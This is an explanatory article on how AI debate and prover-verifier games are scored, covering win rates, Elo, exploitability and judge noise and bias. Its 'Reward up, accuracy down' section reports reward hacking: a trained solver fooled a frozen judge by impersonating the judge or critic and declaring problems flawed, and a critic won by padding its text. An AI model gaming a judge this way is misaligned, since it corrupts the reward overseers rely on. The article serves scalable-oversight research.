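# Judge noise and bias as measurement error in AI debate and prover-verifier games

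## How debates and prover-verifier games are scored

AI debate is a method for getting trustworthy answers from a model that knows more than whoever checks its work. Two language models argue over a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, decides which one wins. In a prover-verifier game, a model called the prover writes a solution, sometimes honestly and sometimes to deceive, and a smaller model called the verifier decides whether to accept it. Both are forms of scalable oversight, which attempts to let people or weak systems supervise stronger ones. In training, the judge's decision becomes the reward.

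A contest is one debate or one prover-verifier exchange on one question. In a prover-verifier game, the verifier is the judge. The judge's decision on a transcript is a verdict, but if the judge reads the same transcript several times, each decision is a vote. Most of the figures that these experiments report about their players, including win rates, ratings and checks on whether training has finished, come from counting verdicts.

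### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) set out the original rules for debate. Two agents see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, after which a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, and each agent tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice argues that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who had never thought about passports now has to settle only that point, instead of the dozens involved in a full comparison of the two places. The transcript follows a single path through a large tree of possible arguments. If both debaters are strong, the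 path they choose is evidence about the rest of the tree, much as one game between Go masters is evidence about which opening move was better.

Debate relies on the empirical claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues hoped that, if this claim holds, honest argument would be the winning strategy and training a model against copies of itself would find it.

Debate is meant to help score work that a program can't check the way it checks a sum or runs a unit test, such as the quality of an essay or whether a coding agent respected what its user wanted. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that human labels for such work are expensive and machine labels are brittle. A model trained directly against a language-model judge also tends to learn whatever convinces that judge, right or wrong, which is known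 as reward hacking. An opponent with a reason to expose flaws should make this harder. In the Google DeepMind blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that only the solver's first answer is used in deployment. They say the critic's only job is to keep the reward accurate, and compare it to a defence attorney who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts.

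*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) surveys earlier work and reports mixed results from self-play training. The training improved judges' accuracy in one experiment. In another, the debaters got better at mathematics but also learned to hack the judge.

Debates come in two main formats, and a win rate means something different in each. In the assigned-answer format, two debaters defend different answers and the judge picks one. In the solver-critic format, a critic comments on a single solution and the judge rules it correct or incorrect.

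### The prover-verifier game

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, based their game on interactive proofs from complexity theory. A trusted but limited verifier tries to answer a yes-or-no question correctly, while a powerful but untrusted prover always tries to get it to answer "yes". The two therefore cooperate when the correct answer is "yes" and compete when it is "no".

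In one prover-verifier task, the verifier must decide whether an image contains a blue plus sign. The prover learns to send the coordinates of the plus, and the verifier looks there. If the image has no plus, the prover sends the coordinates of the most plus-like patch it can find, and the verifier rejects it. This protocol has the two properties that proof systems need: completeness (some prover can always convince the verifier of a true "yes") and soundness (no prover can convince it of a false one).

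Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, applied the game to language models solving grade-school mathematics problems. A single prover model is randomly assigned a helpful or sneaky role. It must write a solution that the verifier accepts, which has to be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the sneaky one. The verifier scores each solution between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be correct. Any solution that fits the prover's role receives a higher reward than any that does not, and among those that fit, the reward rises with the verifier's score. In each round of training, the verifier first learns from known answers to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using solutions from all earlier rounds, and then the prover trains against the new verifier.

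Prover-verifier games train models to produce solutions that people can check, but this training lowers accuracy, a loss known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports 60% accuracy for Kirchner and colleagues' game-trained model, compared with 80% for a model trained on correctness alone. Kim and Lee propose leaving the solver unchanged and training a separate model to translate its solutions into checkable form.

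This kind of verifier scores one solution at a time, with no opponent to object. A cut-off on the score determines whether the verifier accepts or rejects the solution. Completeness is the share of correct solutions from the helpful prover that the verifier accepts, and soundness is the share of incorrect solutions from the sneaky prover that it rejects. The sneaky prover's win rate on incorrect solutions is the verifier's false positive rate.

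### Win rates and ratings

The win rate is the share of contests in which the judge decides for a given player. In the assigned-answer format of *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), a debater wins a question when the judge picks its answer. Because some answers are easier to defend than others, Khan, Hughes and colleagues run every match twice, with the debaters swapping answers for the second run, and average the two win rates. A debater that averages more than one half against another is the more persuasive of the two.

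In self-play, copies of the same player compete against each other. In cross-play, the contest is between different players or between different checkpoints (saved stages) of one player's training. In the assigned-answer format, the average self-play win rate is 50% by construction, so the useful measure is how often the copy defending the correct answer wins, which is the judge's accuracy. A solver and a critic have different jobs, so their self-play win rate can take any value. A solver that wins 70% of its contests may be excellent, or it may face a poor critic or a gullible judge.

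With many players, researchers usually boil the win rates down to Elo ratings, the system that chess uses. Each player gets one number, E, and the difference between two numbers predicts the result:

expected win rate of player 1 = 1 / (1 + 10^((E2 − E1)/400))

Equal ratings predict a 50% win rate. A lead of 100 points predicts 64%, and a win rate of 52% corresponds to a lead of only 14 points. Only differences between ratings affect these predictions, so the zero point is arbitrary. Khan and colleagues assign zero to an unmodified Claude 2.1. They choose the ratings that minimise the squared error between predicted and observed win rates.

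Ratings of this kind are relative. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) note in *Approximate Exploitability* that the ranking can change with the population of players, and that head-to-head results mislead when strength is not transitive, as in rock-paper-scissors. A player with a high rating has beaten the opponents it met, but it might still lose badly to one it never met.

### Best response, equilibrium and exploitability

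That hidden weakness has to be measured separately. In an invented debate, Alice defends a solution and Bob attacks it. Alice can spell out every step or rely on a known theorem. Bob can attack the calculation or the assumptions. Each cell in the table gives Alice's win rate for one pair of choices, and Bob wins the remaining debates.

| | Bob attacks the calculation | Bob attacks the assumptions |
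|---|---|---|
| Alice spells out every step | 40% | 60% |
| Alice leans on a theorem | 70% | 30% |

A best response is the strategy that does best against a given opponent's strategy. If Alice always relies on a theorem, Bob's best response is to attack the assumptions, and she wins 30% of contests. If she always spells out the steps, he attacks the calculation and she wins 40%. She can do better by mixing the two, spelling out every step with probability p. She then wins 40p + 70(1 − p) = 70 − 30p percent of contests against an attack on the calculation, and 60p + 30(1 − p) = 30 + 30p percent against an attack on the assumptions. The two are equal at p = 2/3, where she wins 50% whatever Bob does. Solving for Bob's mix in the same way gives an even split between his two attacks. Neither player can then gain by changing strategy alone, so this pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, and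 Alice's 50% win rate is the value of the game.

Suppose training stops with Alice at p = 0.6 and Bob splitting evenly. Alice still wins 50% of the time, and the self-play record shows no problem. But if Bob attacks the assumptions every time, she wins only 48%. This difference of two percentage points is the exploitability gap, which is how much more an opponent could win by switching to its best reply against a fixed player.

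Published definitions of exploitability differ by a constant factor. Timbers and colleagues measure how far each player falls below the value of the game when facing a best response. They add up these shortfalls to get NashConv, then divide by the number of players to get exploitability. In the example, Alice falls short by two points and Bob by none, so NashConv is two points and exploitability is one. *ApproxED* (2023), a paper on computing equilibria, describes the same idea as the amount that players can gain by changing strategy on their own.

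A player's head-to-head score can differ greatly from its exploitability. Timbers and colleagues trained an agent to play Leduc poker, a miniature version of the game. A strong equilibrium-seeking program beat the agent by 0.72 per game, but the agent's NashConv, a measure of exploitability, was 4.78, slightly worse than the 4.74 of a player that chose its moves at random. In games too large to compute an exact best response, they freeze the player, train an opponent against it, and use the opponent's winnings to estimate exploitability. Debate is also too large for an exact best response, and its estimate depends on the judge as well.

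A gap of zero would not prove that the players are honest. Anil and colleagues show that a Nash equilibrium can include a verifier that ignores its prover, because neither side can set up a useful protocol alone. They avoid this by having the verifier commit to its strategy first and the prover then choose its best response. In their analysis, the resulting Stackelberg equilibrium yields a complete and sound protocol, provided that the verifier commits before it sees the problem.

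### Why a few points matter

Debate as a safety method needs answers to two questions, and both can turn on small differences in win rate.

A flat self-play win rate is weak evidence that training has settled, because solver and critic may both be improving, or cycling through strategies, at the same pace. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), an outline of how a developer might argue that a debate-trained system is safe, makes an approximate global equilibrium the goal of training and calls for guarantees that the models explored enough to reach it. In practice, evidence of an equilibrium means failing to find an opponent that does noticeably better, which near the end of training is likely to mean better by a few points.

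The other question is whether training rewards honesty. If the debater with the correct answer wins 52% of contests between equally skilled opponents, training slightly favours defending the truth. At 48% it slightly favours defending the wrong answer, and even a slight incentive can become a habit over a long training run. On 291 questions, the number in the tournament described below, the difference between 52% and 50% is about six verdicts. Judges err in several ways, and a small amount of error could change that many verdicts.

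### A tournament over hidden stories

Most of the worked examples on this subject come from two experiments. The older one, by Khan and colleagues (2024), uses models that are now well out of date, but few debate experiments describe their scoring as fully.

The questions come from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, and concern science-fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens (word fragments). The debaters can read the story, but the judge cannot. Each question has two candidate answers, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that all readers with unlimited time answered correctly but fewer than half of hurried readers did. The debate lasts three rounds, and both debaters write at the same time in each round. Each argument must be 70 to 150 words long. Debaters may quote the story, and a simple text match marks each quotation as verified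 or unverified for the judge.

The 20 players are variants of four language models. Some variants write up to 32 candidate arguments and submit the one that a second model, prompted much like the judge, rates most persuasive. Others revise their arguments after criticism. The tournament used the Swiss system, in which each round pairs players with similar scores who have not yet met. Its four rounds had 40 pairings, compared with 190 in a full round robin. Each pair debated under both assignments of answers, which gave 80 win rates on 291 questions each, or 23,280 debates in total.

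GPT-4-Turbo judged the debates at temperature 0, which removes deliberate randomness from a model's output. It read each debate twice, with the debaters' positions in the prompt swapped the second time to correct for any tendency to favour whichever side comes first or second. Exchanging the debaters' answers is a separate step that corrects for questions on which one side is easier to argue. To measure the judge's accuracy, Khan and colleagues ran self-play debates on 400 other questions. They also had human judges assess a smaller set of debates.

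### Training a solver and a critic

The second experiment trains its debaters on competition-style mathematics problems. It comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026), the paper behind the blog post of the same name, and starts from a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under different prompts, a single set of weights plays both Alice, who writes a solution, and Bob, who writes a critique. Both can reason privately before they write. The judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stays frozen throughout. It solves about 66% of the problems on its own. Alice starts slightly below that level and soon passes it.

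The judge reads the problem, Alice's solution and Bob's critique, and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. It does this eight times independently. Alice's reward r is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is 1 − r. If six of the eight votes favour Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. The rewards sum to one instead of zero, but this doesn't change the equilibria. Bob must stay within a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and loses reward in proportion to any excess.

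Kenton and colleagues compare this debate with two other training methods. In the baseline, there is no Bob, and the judge rules on Alice's solution alone. In the other, an answer checker replaces the judge, which gives a rough ceiling on what training could achieve. They ran the baseline three times, debate four times with varying word limits and prompts, and the answer-checker version once. In some further runs, they let Alice write a rebuttal, or weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words.

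To test whether learning had settled, each checkpoint of Alice played against Bobs from 5% of the training run earlier and later, and each checkpoint of Bob played against Alices chosen the same way. A player is still improving if its later checkpoints keep winning more often against the same opponent checkpoint.

Every problem has an answer key, but the main debate runs don't use it to compute the reward. The key serves to measure Alice's accuracy and how closely the judge's verdicts match the correct answers, which Kenton and colleagues express as a correlation between verdict and key. The cross-play win rates are based on the judge's verdicts alone.

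## What counts as an error in a verdict

People use win rates to answer two questions, and only one of them needs an answer key. Kenton and colleagues' experiment has an answer key, so it is natural to call the judge wrong when its verdict differs from the key.

Whether a judge's preference for confident prose counts as an error depends on what the experimenter wants to know. If they want to know who wins under this particular judge, the preference helps determine the payoffs, just as the rules do, and confident prose is a good move. The preference is an error if they want to know who would win under the reference verdict, which is the verdict they are trying to recover, from an answer key or a trusted human.

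*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) distinguishes the measured win rate, p, which is the probability that the judge decides for a player, from the true win rate, θ, which is the probability that the reference verdict favors that player. Counting the judge's verdicts estimates p rather than θ, however many contests are counted. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same distinction to pairs of responses, where θ is the share of prompts on which a human annotator prefers the first response.

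Suppose a judge reads one transcript 100 times and decides for Alice 70 times. Under this judge, the transcript is worth 0.7 to her. A single vote is a rough estimate of that value, and judge noise only adds variance, which more votes reduce. Now suppose the reference verdict is for Bob. Then 70 of the 100 votes are wrong, and another thousand readings would only measure that error rate more precisely. If the judge favored Alice because she wrote more, the errors come from judge bias.

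Noise distorts the estimate of θ even when it favours neither player, because random reversals pull every win rate towards 50%. If a judge reverses one verdict in ten at random, a player that should win 60 of 100 contests keeps 54 of those wins and gains 4 from the 40 contests it should lose, so its measured win rate is 58%.

### Convergence under one judge

The judge's verdicts are arguably enough to tell whether training has converged. The verdicts are also the reward, so a player that can't win more of them gains nothing by changing strategy, even if some verdicts are wrong. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* proposes freezing Alice, training Bob further against her, and checking whether her reward drops, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers. If her reward barely drops, that is evidence that she was not avoiding high-reward strategies during training.

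The result holds only for the judge in use. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) point out in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that replacing the judge can change a score even when the responses stay the same. The new judge may be more capable or may just have different biases, and its accuracy alone doesn't settle which. No judge they tested came first on all four datasets. Players at equilibrium under one judge may therefore have room to improve under its replacement.

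Players can also converge on fooling the judge, and a game that one side nearly always wins this way can look very stable. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob learned to win on almost every problem by writing at length.

### Safety needs a reference verdict

The safety case sketch must show that the system reaches an approximate equilibrium and that it then makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases. The judge's verdicts may support the first claim, but the second needs a standard for what counts as a mistake. The sketch infers the second claim from the first by assuming "good human input", meaning that the human judgments behind the reward favour correct answers reliably enough.

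Judges sometimes become more accurate as debaters learn to win, as Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They needed questions with known answers to measure this improvement.

A good reference verdict may not exist. Kenton and colleagues' answer key covers only the final answer, so a solution that reaches it by faulty reasoning counts as correct. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) treat human labels as the truth and assume that annotators either agree or have a procedure for settling disagreements. For tasks with no answer key, Kenton and colleagues suggest using a more powerful judge, kept out of training, as a proxy, but that judge will also make errors.

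*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that comparisons alone can't separate the quality of a response from the judge's preferences in presentation, so collecting more verdicts from the same judge doesn't help. If elaborate answers keep winning, they may be better or the judge may favor elaboration, and the verdicts would look the same either way. To tell these apart, an experimenter needs outside labels or an explicit assumption.

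The reference verdict also has to suit the format. An answer key works well in the solver-critic format, because θ is then the solver's accuracy. It would be useless for rating players in Khan and colleagues' tournament, where the debaters swap answers. Each defends the correct answer exactly half the time, so a judge that always followed the key would give every player a 50% win rate. The spread in the ratings comes entirely from verdicts that depart from the key, so the ratings measure how persuasive players are with that judge.

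### From the true win rate to the measured one

Two numbers describe how a judge errs. Sensitivity, q1, is the chance that it decides for a player when the reference verdict is a win. Specificity, q0, is the chance that it decides against the player when the reference verdict is a loss. A measured win is therefore either a true win that the judge recognised or a true loss that it got wrong:

p = θ × q1 + (1 − θ) × (1 − q0)

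Collecting the terms in θ gives

p = J × θ + (1 − q0), where J = q1 + q0 − 1.

J is the judge's discrimination, which is 1 for a perfect judge. When J is 0, the verdicts carry no information and every player gets the same measured win rate. When J is below 0, better players get lower scores. Epidemiologists use the same formula to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

A judge with q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.7 has J = 0.6. If a player's true win rate is 50%, then in every 100 contests this judge records 45 of the player's 50 wins as wins, along with 15 of the 50 losses, so the player's measured win rate is 60%. The table gives other cases.

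| True win rate | Measured win rate | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 50% | +16.7 |
| 50% | 60% | +10 |
| 55% | 63% | +8 |
| 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 95% | 87% | −8 |

Lee and colleagues use the same error rates as an example. The judge's verdicts overstate a player's win rate when the true rate is below 75%, because there are many losses to misread as wins, and understate it when the true rate is above 75%. Two players with true win rates of 50% and 55% are measured at 60% and 63%, so the gap shrinks from 5 points to 3 and takes more contests to detect. A researcher who knows q1 and q0 can invert the formula to recover the true win rate, θ.

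As long as both players face the same error rates and J is positive, the better player still has the higher measured win rate. The win rate itself is less reliable than the ranking. With this judge, a player who truly wins one contest in three appears to be even with its opponent. That matters when the question is whether the honest side wins more than half the time.

These error rates are realistic. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of automatic verifiers, cites a language-model verifier that accepted 33.6% of wrong solutions and rejected 16.2% of correct ones on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Its J of about 0.5 would halve every gap. The survey also describes AceMath-7B-RM, which errs mostly by rejecting correct solutions. On test sets with deliberately corrupted solutions, it accepted 2.0% of wrong solutions and rejected 39.2% of correct ones, for a J of 0.59. The two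 verifiers discriminate about equally well, but a player who is right half the time would score 59% with the first and 31% with the second.

More recent models can lean towards rejection too. *VerifierBench* (2026) had 19 models, including GPT-6 Astra, write programs to check the work of AI agents. Depending on the model, the programs accepted 21% to 70% of valid solutions and rejected 79% to 96% of invalid ones.

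### Errors that favour one player

The ranking is reliable only if the judge errs equally often for both players. Suppose two players both have a true win rate of 50%, but the flaws in the second player's losing arguments are harder to spot, so that q0 is 0.6 for that player instead of 0.7. The first player's measured win rate is still 60%. In 100 contests, the second player is still awarded 45 of the 50 it should win, but is also awarded 20 of the 50 it should lose, for a measured win rate of 65%. Running more contests will not remove this 5-point gap between equal players.

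Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives the general rule. Each player's score is off by

b = (1 − q0)(1 − θ) − (1 − q1)θ,

which is the share of contests wrongly awarded to the player minus the share wrongly taken away. The error in a measured gap is the difference between the two players' values of b. In the example, they are 15 and 10 points. Equal error rates don't make b equal unless the true win rates are equal too, which is why the gap between 50% and 55% shrank.

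A good overall accuracy figure can hide all of this. Crayton asked six models about films, cities and scientists that don't exist, then measured how often different follow-up prompts led them to make unsupported claims. The automatic scorer had a high F1 of 0.916, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, yet its false positive rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another. In a separate check on 300 matched cases, a prompt expressing certainty raised unsupported claims over a neutral prompt by 9.3 points according to the scorer, but by 2.3 points according to the reference labels, too small a rise to distinguish from zero. The reference labels came from another language model, so the 7-point gap is a disagreement between two models, but a third model's labels also showed a 2.3-point rise.

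In debate, the judge's error rate is likely to vary with the player's skill. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's solutions. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models tended to contradict themselves, while strong ones made a mistake early and then reasoned consistently from it, which is harder to catch. If Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B were each right half the time and the verifier accepted 90% of their correct solutions, their measured win rates would be 61% and 86.5%.

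Sensitivity changed little from one solver to another, but it fell on harder problems. Verifiers often worked out their own answer for comparison, got it wrong and then rejected a correct solution. Equally skilled players can therefore get different error rates if they face different questions.

Fiedler found a case in which a judge's unequal errors reversed the ranking of two models. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was right 76.6% of the time and Qwen 2.5 7B 71.8%, a 4.8-point lead for Gemma. The judge, Mistral Large, saw each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct one. It recognised 99% of Qwen's correct solutions but only 75% of Gemma's, and its verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind.

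Errors can also cancel by luck. On law questions, the same judge measured the two models' accuracies at 72% and 70%, when their true accuracies were 33% and 31%. The measured gap was 2.5 points and the true gap was 2.6, so the judge would have seemed very good to anyone who checked only the gap.

### How a biased judge changes the best strategy

The judge's error rates may depend on how players choose to argue during training. The table below shows why this matters, using the invented debate between Alice and Bob. It takes the debate's win rates as the reference verdict and adds two imperfect judges. The first has q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.7 throughout. The second is too easily persuaded by theorems, so its q0 drops to 0.5 whenever Alice relies on one.

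| Alice's win rate | Reference verdict | Same errors throughout | Weakness for theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step; Bob attacks the calculation | 40% | 54% | 54% |
| Every step; Bob attacks the assumptions | 60% | 66% | 66% |
| Theorem; Bob attacks the calculation | 70% | 72% | 78% |
| Theorem; Bob attacks the assumptions | 30% | 48% | 62% |
| How often Alice spells out every step at equilibrium | 67% | 67% | 57% |

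If the judge's error rates are the same throughout, the errors change every payoff by the same formula, so the best strategies don't change. An exploitability gap is multiplied by J. With J = 0.6, the 2 points that Bob could gain when Alice spelled out every step 60% of the time become 1.2.

The second judge shifts the equilibrium so that Alice relies on theorems more often, and Bob can't win more of this judge's verdicts by changing strategy. Training has converged, but under the reference verdict Bob could hold Alice to 47%, about 3 points below the value of the game, by attacking her assumptions every time.

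Alice will tend to learn in training to exploit a systematic weakness in the judge, but she can't learn to exploit random reversals at a fixed rate, because no way of arguing makes them more likely.

### Reward up, accuracy down

Kenton and colleagues watched this happen. The correlation they report between verdict and answer key is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). A true positive (TP) is a correct answer that the judge accepts, and a false positive (FP) is a wrong answer that it accepts. True negatives (TN) and false negatives (FN) are the wrong and correct answers that it rejects. Then

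MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for no relation and −1 for complete disagreement. For the judge with q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.7 and a solver that is right half the time, the four counts per 100 solutions are 45, 15, 35 and 5, and the MCC is 0.61.

MCC is J multiplied by √(θ(1 − θ) / (p(1 − p))), so it also depends on how often the solver is right. If that solver improved to 90% accuracy and the judge's error rates stayed the same, the MCC would fall to 0.49. A falling MCC therefore doesn't prove that a player is exploiting the judge.

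The evidence is stronger in the baseline, without Bob. On problems held out from training, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell, and the MCC declined steadily. A measured win rate can't rise while the true one falls if the error rates are constant and J is positive. The judge was frozen, so the change had to come from Alice, who learned to write solutions it misjudged more often.

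Her methods were crude. She declared problems flawed, used authoritative language and inserted comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such impersonation, and by 60% almost all did. During training, the judge's written responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and its checks became more superficial.

With Bob in the game, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and Alice's accuracy levelled off near its peak instead of falling. She still took shortcuts and sometimes called a problem flawed, but the impersonation did not appear. Her accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the baseline and 77.3% when an answer checker supplied the reward. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer checker.

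The 2-point gain at the peak is less certain than Kenton and colleagues calculate. They put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.9%, but acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The debate runs also used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Slower learning could account for some of the delay in exploiting the judge. The difference in how the two accuracy curves change over training is better evidence for debate, and it matters more in practice because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

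The runs with a weakened judge support the same conclusion. When Alice could also write a rebuttal, the MCC started lower than in the standard debate but declined at a similar rate, and her accuracy was almost as high. Kenton and colleagues suggest that how quickly a judge gets worse may matter more than how good it is at the start, although a lower MCC does slow learning.

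## Position bias: labels, order and the last word

In Kenton and colleagues' baseline, Alice misled the judge with what she wrote. A judge can also favour a player for something outside the player's control, such as appearing first in the prompt. Researchers usually call this position bias, but the name covers four effects that need different remedies.

| Effect | What the judge favours | How an experimenter can balance it |
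|---|---|---|
| Label | The name "A" or the name "B" | Exchange the names and leave the text where it is |
| Place | The text or answer option that comes first (or second) in the prompt | Print the same material in the other order |
| Last word | The debater who makes the final statement | Let the other debater finish, which may take a new debate |
| Side | Arguing for a claim, or against it | Have the debaters exchange sides and debate again |

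Most debate prompts tie several sources of position bias together. In the transcripts of Khan and colleagues, Debater A always goes first, so swapping the debaters changes the label, the speaking order and who gets the last word. The swap balances all three, but if the verdict changes, there is no way to tell which one caused it.

A preference for a label or a place is an error under any sensible reference verdict. A preference for the last speaker or for one side of the question is less clearly an error. The last speaker has a real advantage, because they can answer everything the opponent said without being rebutted, and one side may be easier to defend.

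### Pulling the effects apart

Liu, Liu and He (2024) studied the effects separately in *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*. Their debates came from debate.org, a website where one user argued for a motion (Pro), another argued against it (Con), and an audience voted. Con won 55% to 63% of these debates, depending on the number of rounds, and often had the last word. To remove this imbalance, the researchers selected 1,300 debates in which Pro and Con each opened half the time, and each won half the time regardless of who opened. The side that speaks last should therefore win exactly 50% of these debates by the audience's vote.

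The table shows how GPT-3.5 judged these debates under four pairs of labels, with Pro always first among the answer options. The percentages come from the published counts.

| Labels for Pro and Con | Pro's win rate when Pro finishes | Pro's win rate when Con finishes | Win rate of whichever side finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 61% | 33% | 64% |
| P and C | 62% | 29% | 67% |
| 1 and −1 | 37% | 11% | 63% |
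| Pro and Con | 65% | 37% | 64% |

Speaking last was worth 13 to 17 points regardless of the labels. The labels could matter even more, since changing them from A and B to 1 and −1 cut Pro's overall win rate from 47% to 24% on the same debates.

The order of the options had a separate effect. GPT-3.5 chose Con more often when the prompt listed Con second, with every pair of labels. When Liu and colleagues shuffled both the labels and the order, GPT-3.5 still leaned towards Pro, perhaps because it tends to agree with whatever the motion proposes. This lean was less obvious in GPT-4.

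With the labels A and B, label and position favoured Con while side favoured Pro, and these biases offset each other enough to leave Pro with an overall win rate of 47%. A different prompt could upset that balance. Both models are now long outdated, and Liu and colleagues warn that later models may not share these biases, so the experiment's design is more useful today than the sizes of the effects.

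### What swapping does to a win rate

Suppose that in a share f of contests a judge picks whichever player comes first, regardless of content, and that it follows the reference verdict in the rest. A player with true win rate θ then has a measured win rate of

- f + (1 − f)θ if it always comes first,
- (1 − f)θ if it always comes second,
- f/2 + (1 − f)θ if it comes first half the time.

With f = 0.15, a player with a true win rate of 60% scores 66% when placed first and 51% when placed second. Its true lead of 70 Elo points would therefore be measured as 115 points in the first position and 7 in the second.

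Balancing the order gives 58.5%, or a lead of about 60 Elo points. This removes the shift, since two equal players would now both score 50%, but the measured gap between the players is still smaller than it should be. The verdict depends only on position in 15 contests out of 100, and balancing the order makes the results of those contests random. The judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 92.5%, so its discrimination, J, is 0.85. In this model J is always 1 − f, where f is the fraction of contests decided only by position, and rearranging the players can't raise it.

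Khan and colleagues could swap the debaters without running a new debate because neither debater replies to the other within a round. The debaters' prompts don't mention the letters A and B or the opponent's name, so the arguments don't contain them. A program can then exchange the two sides' arguments throughout, and the transcript still reads naturally.

The swap also protects the measure of judge accuracy. If the correct answer were always A, a judge that always chose A would score 100%, but with both orders it scores 50%. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without chat training, chose A every time when Khan and colleagues tried to get confidence estimates from it.

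### What a flip rate measures

The flip rate is the share of verdicts that change when the two sides swap places in the prompt. For the judge in the example, it equals f, because the side that deserves to win always wins when listed first and loses 15% of the time when listed second.

Yang and colleagues measured flip rates on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers designed to be hard to judge. Their smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, changed 32.0% of its verdicts when the answers were swapped. The MiniMax judges changed between 11.7% and 14.7%, and the newest one tested, MiniMax-M2.7, had the highest rate of them. Across eight judges, the correlation between accuracy and flip rate was −0.957. Some of this correlation is arithmetic, since a judge that flips must be wrong in one of the two orders.

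If all the flips came from a preference for one position, a player with a true win rate of 60% would score about 58.5% with MiniMax-M2.7 as the judge and 56.8% with Qwen3-1.7B, after balancing positions. These figures are rough guides for debate, because LLMBar compares single answers with no rebuttals.

A flip rate also includes judge noise. A judge with no preference for either place that reverses a share r of its verdicts at random will give inconsistent verdicts on 2r(1 − r) of pairs. With r = 8%, that comes to 14.7%, the same as MiniMax-M2.7's flip rate. Yang and colleagues kept the randomness in the judges' output low, which makes noise a less likely explanation, but the flip rate alone can't rule it out. An experimenter can check by having the judge read the transcript twice in the same order and measuring how often the verdict changes, or by counting how many flips favour each place.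 Noise should favour first and second place about equally.

In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) counted how often position bias went in each direction. Three judges compared 1,000 pairs of news summaries in both orders, with the randomness setting at zero. The judges could declare a tie, so some order-dependent verdicts fit neither of the two patterns in the table.

| Judge | Order-dependent verdicts | Chose first place both times | Chose second place both times | Estimated β |
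|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | −0.11 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | −0.57 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | −2.35 |

All three favoured the second position, but to very different degrees. The prompt required a single letter with no reasoning, which may have strengthened the bias. A judge that works through a debate before answering might do better.

The last column comes from a model in which place matters most when a contest is close. Let d be the advantage that a response has because of its content, and β the judge's preference for first place, which is negative if the judge prefers second. Leaving ties aside, the logarithm of the odds that the response wins is

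- 2d + 2β when it comes first,
- 2d − 2β when it comes second.

Adding the results from the two orders cancels β and isolates the content advantage d, while subtracting them isolates the position preference β. With only one order, an experimenter measures only d + β and cannot distinguish a strong response shown to a neutral judge from a weaker response in a position the judge favours.

By the formula, Claude Haiku 4.5 would pick the first of two equally good summaries about 1% of the time, compared with 24% for GPT-4o-mini and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. If a response would win 60% of the time on content alone, its win rate averaged over both orders is 59.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 57.4% with GPT-4o-mini and 50.4% with Claude Haiku 4.5. This averaging favors neither response under any of the three judges, but with Claude Haiku 4.5 it leaves almost no difference between their scores.

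Swapping the order only when the judge is unsure would miss some verdicts that depend on the order. Khan and colleagues expected a judge to be near 50% confidence whenever the order decided its verdict, and they checked this using the probabilities that GPT-4-Turbo gave to the letters A and B. Its average confidence was lower when the swap reversed the verdict, but in a quarter of the reversed cases it was over 98% confident.

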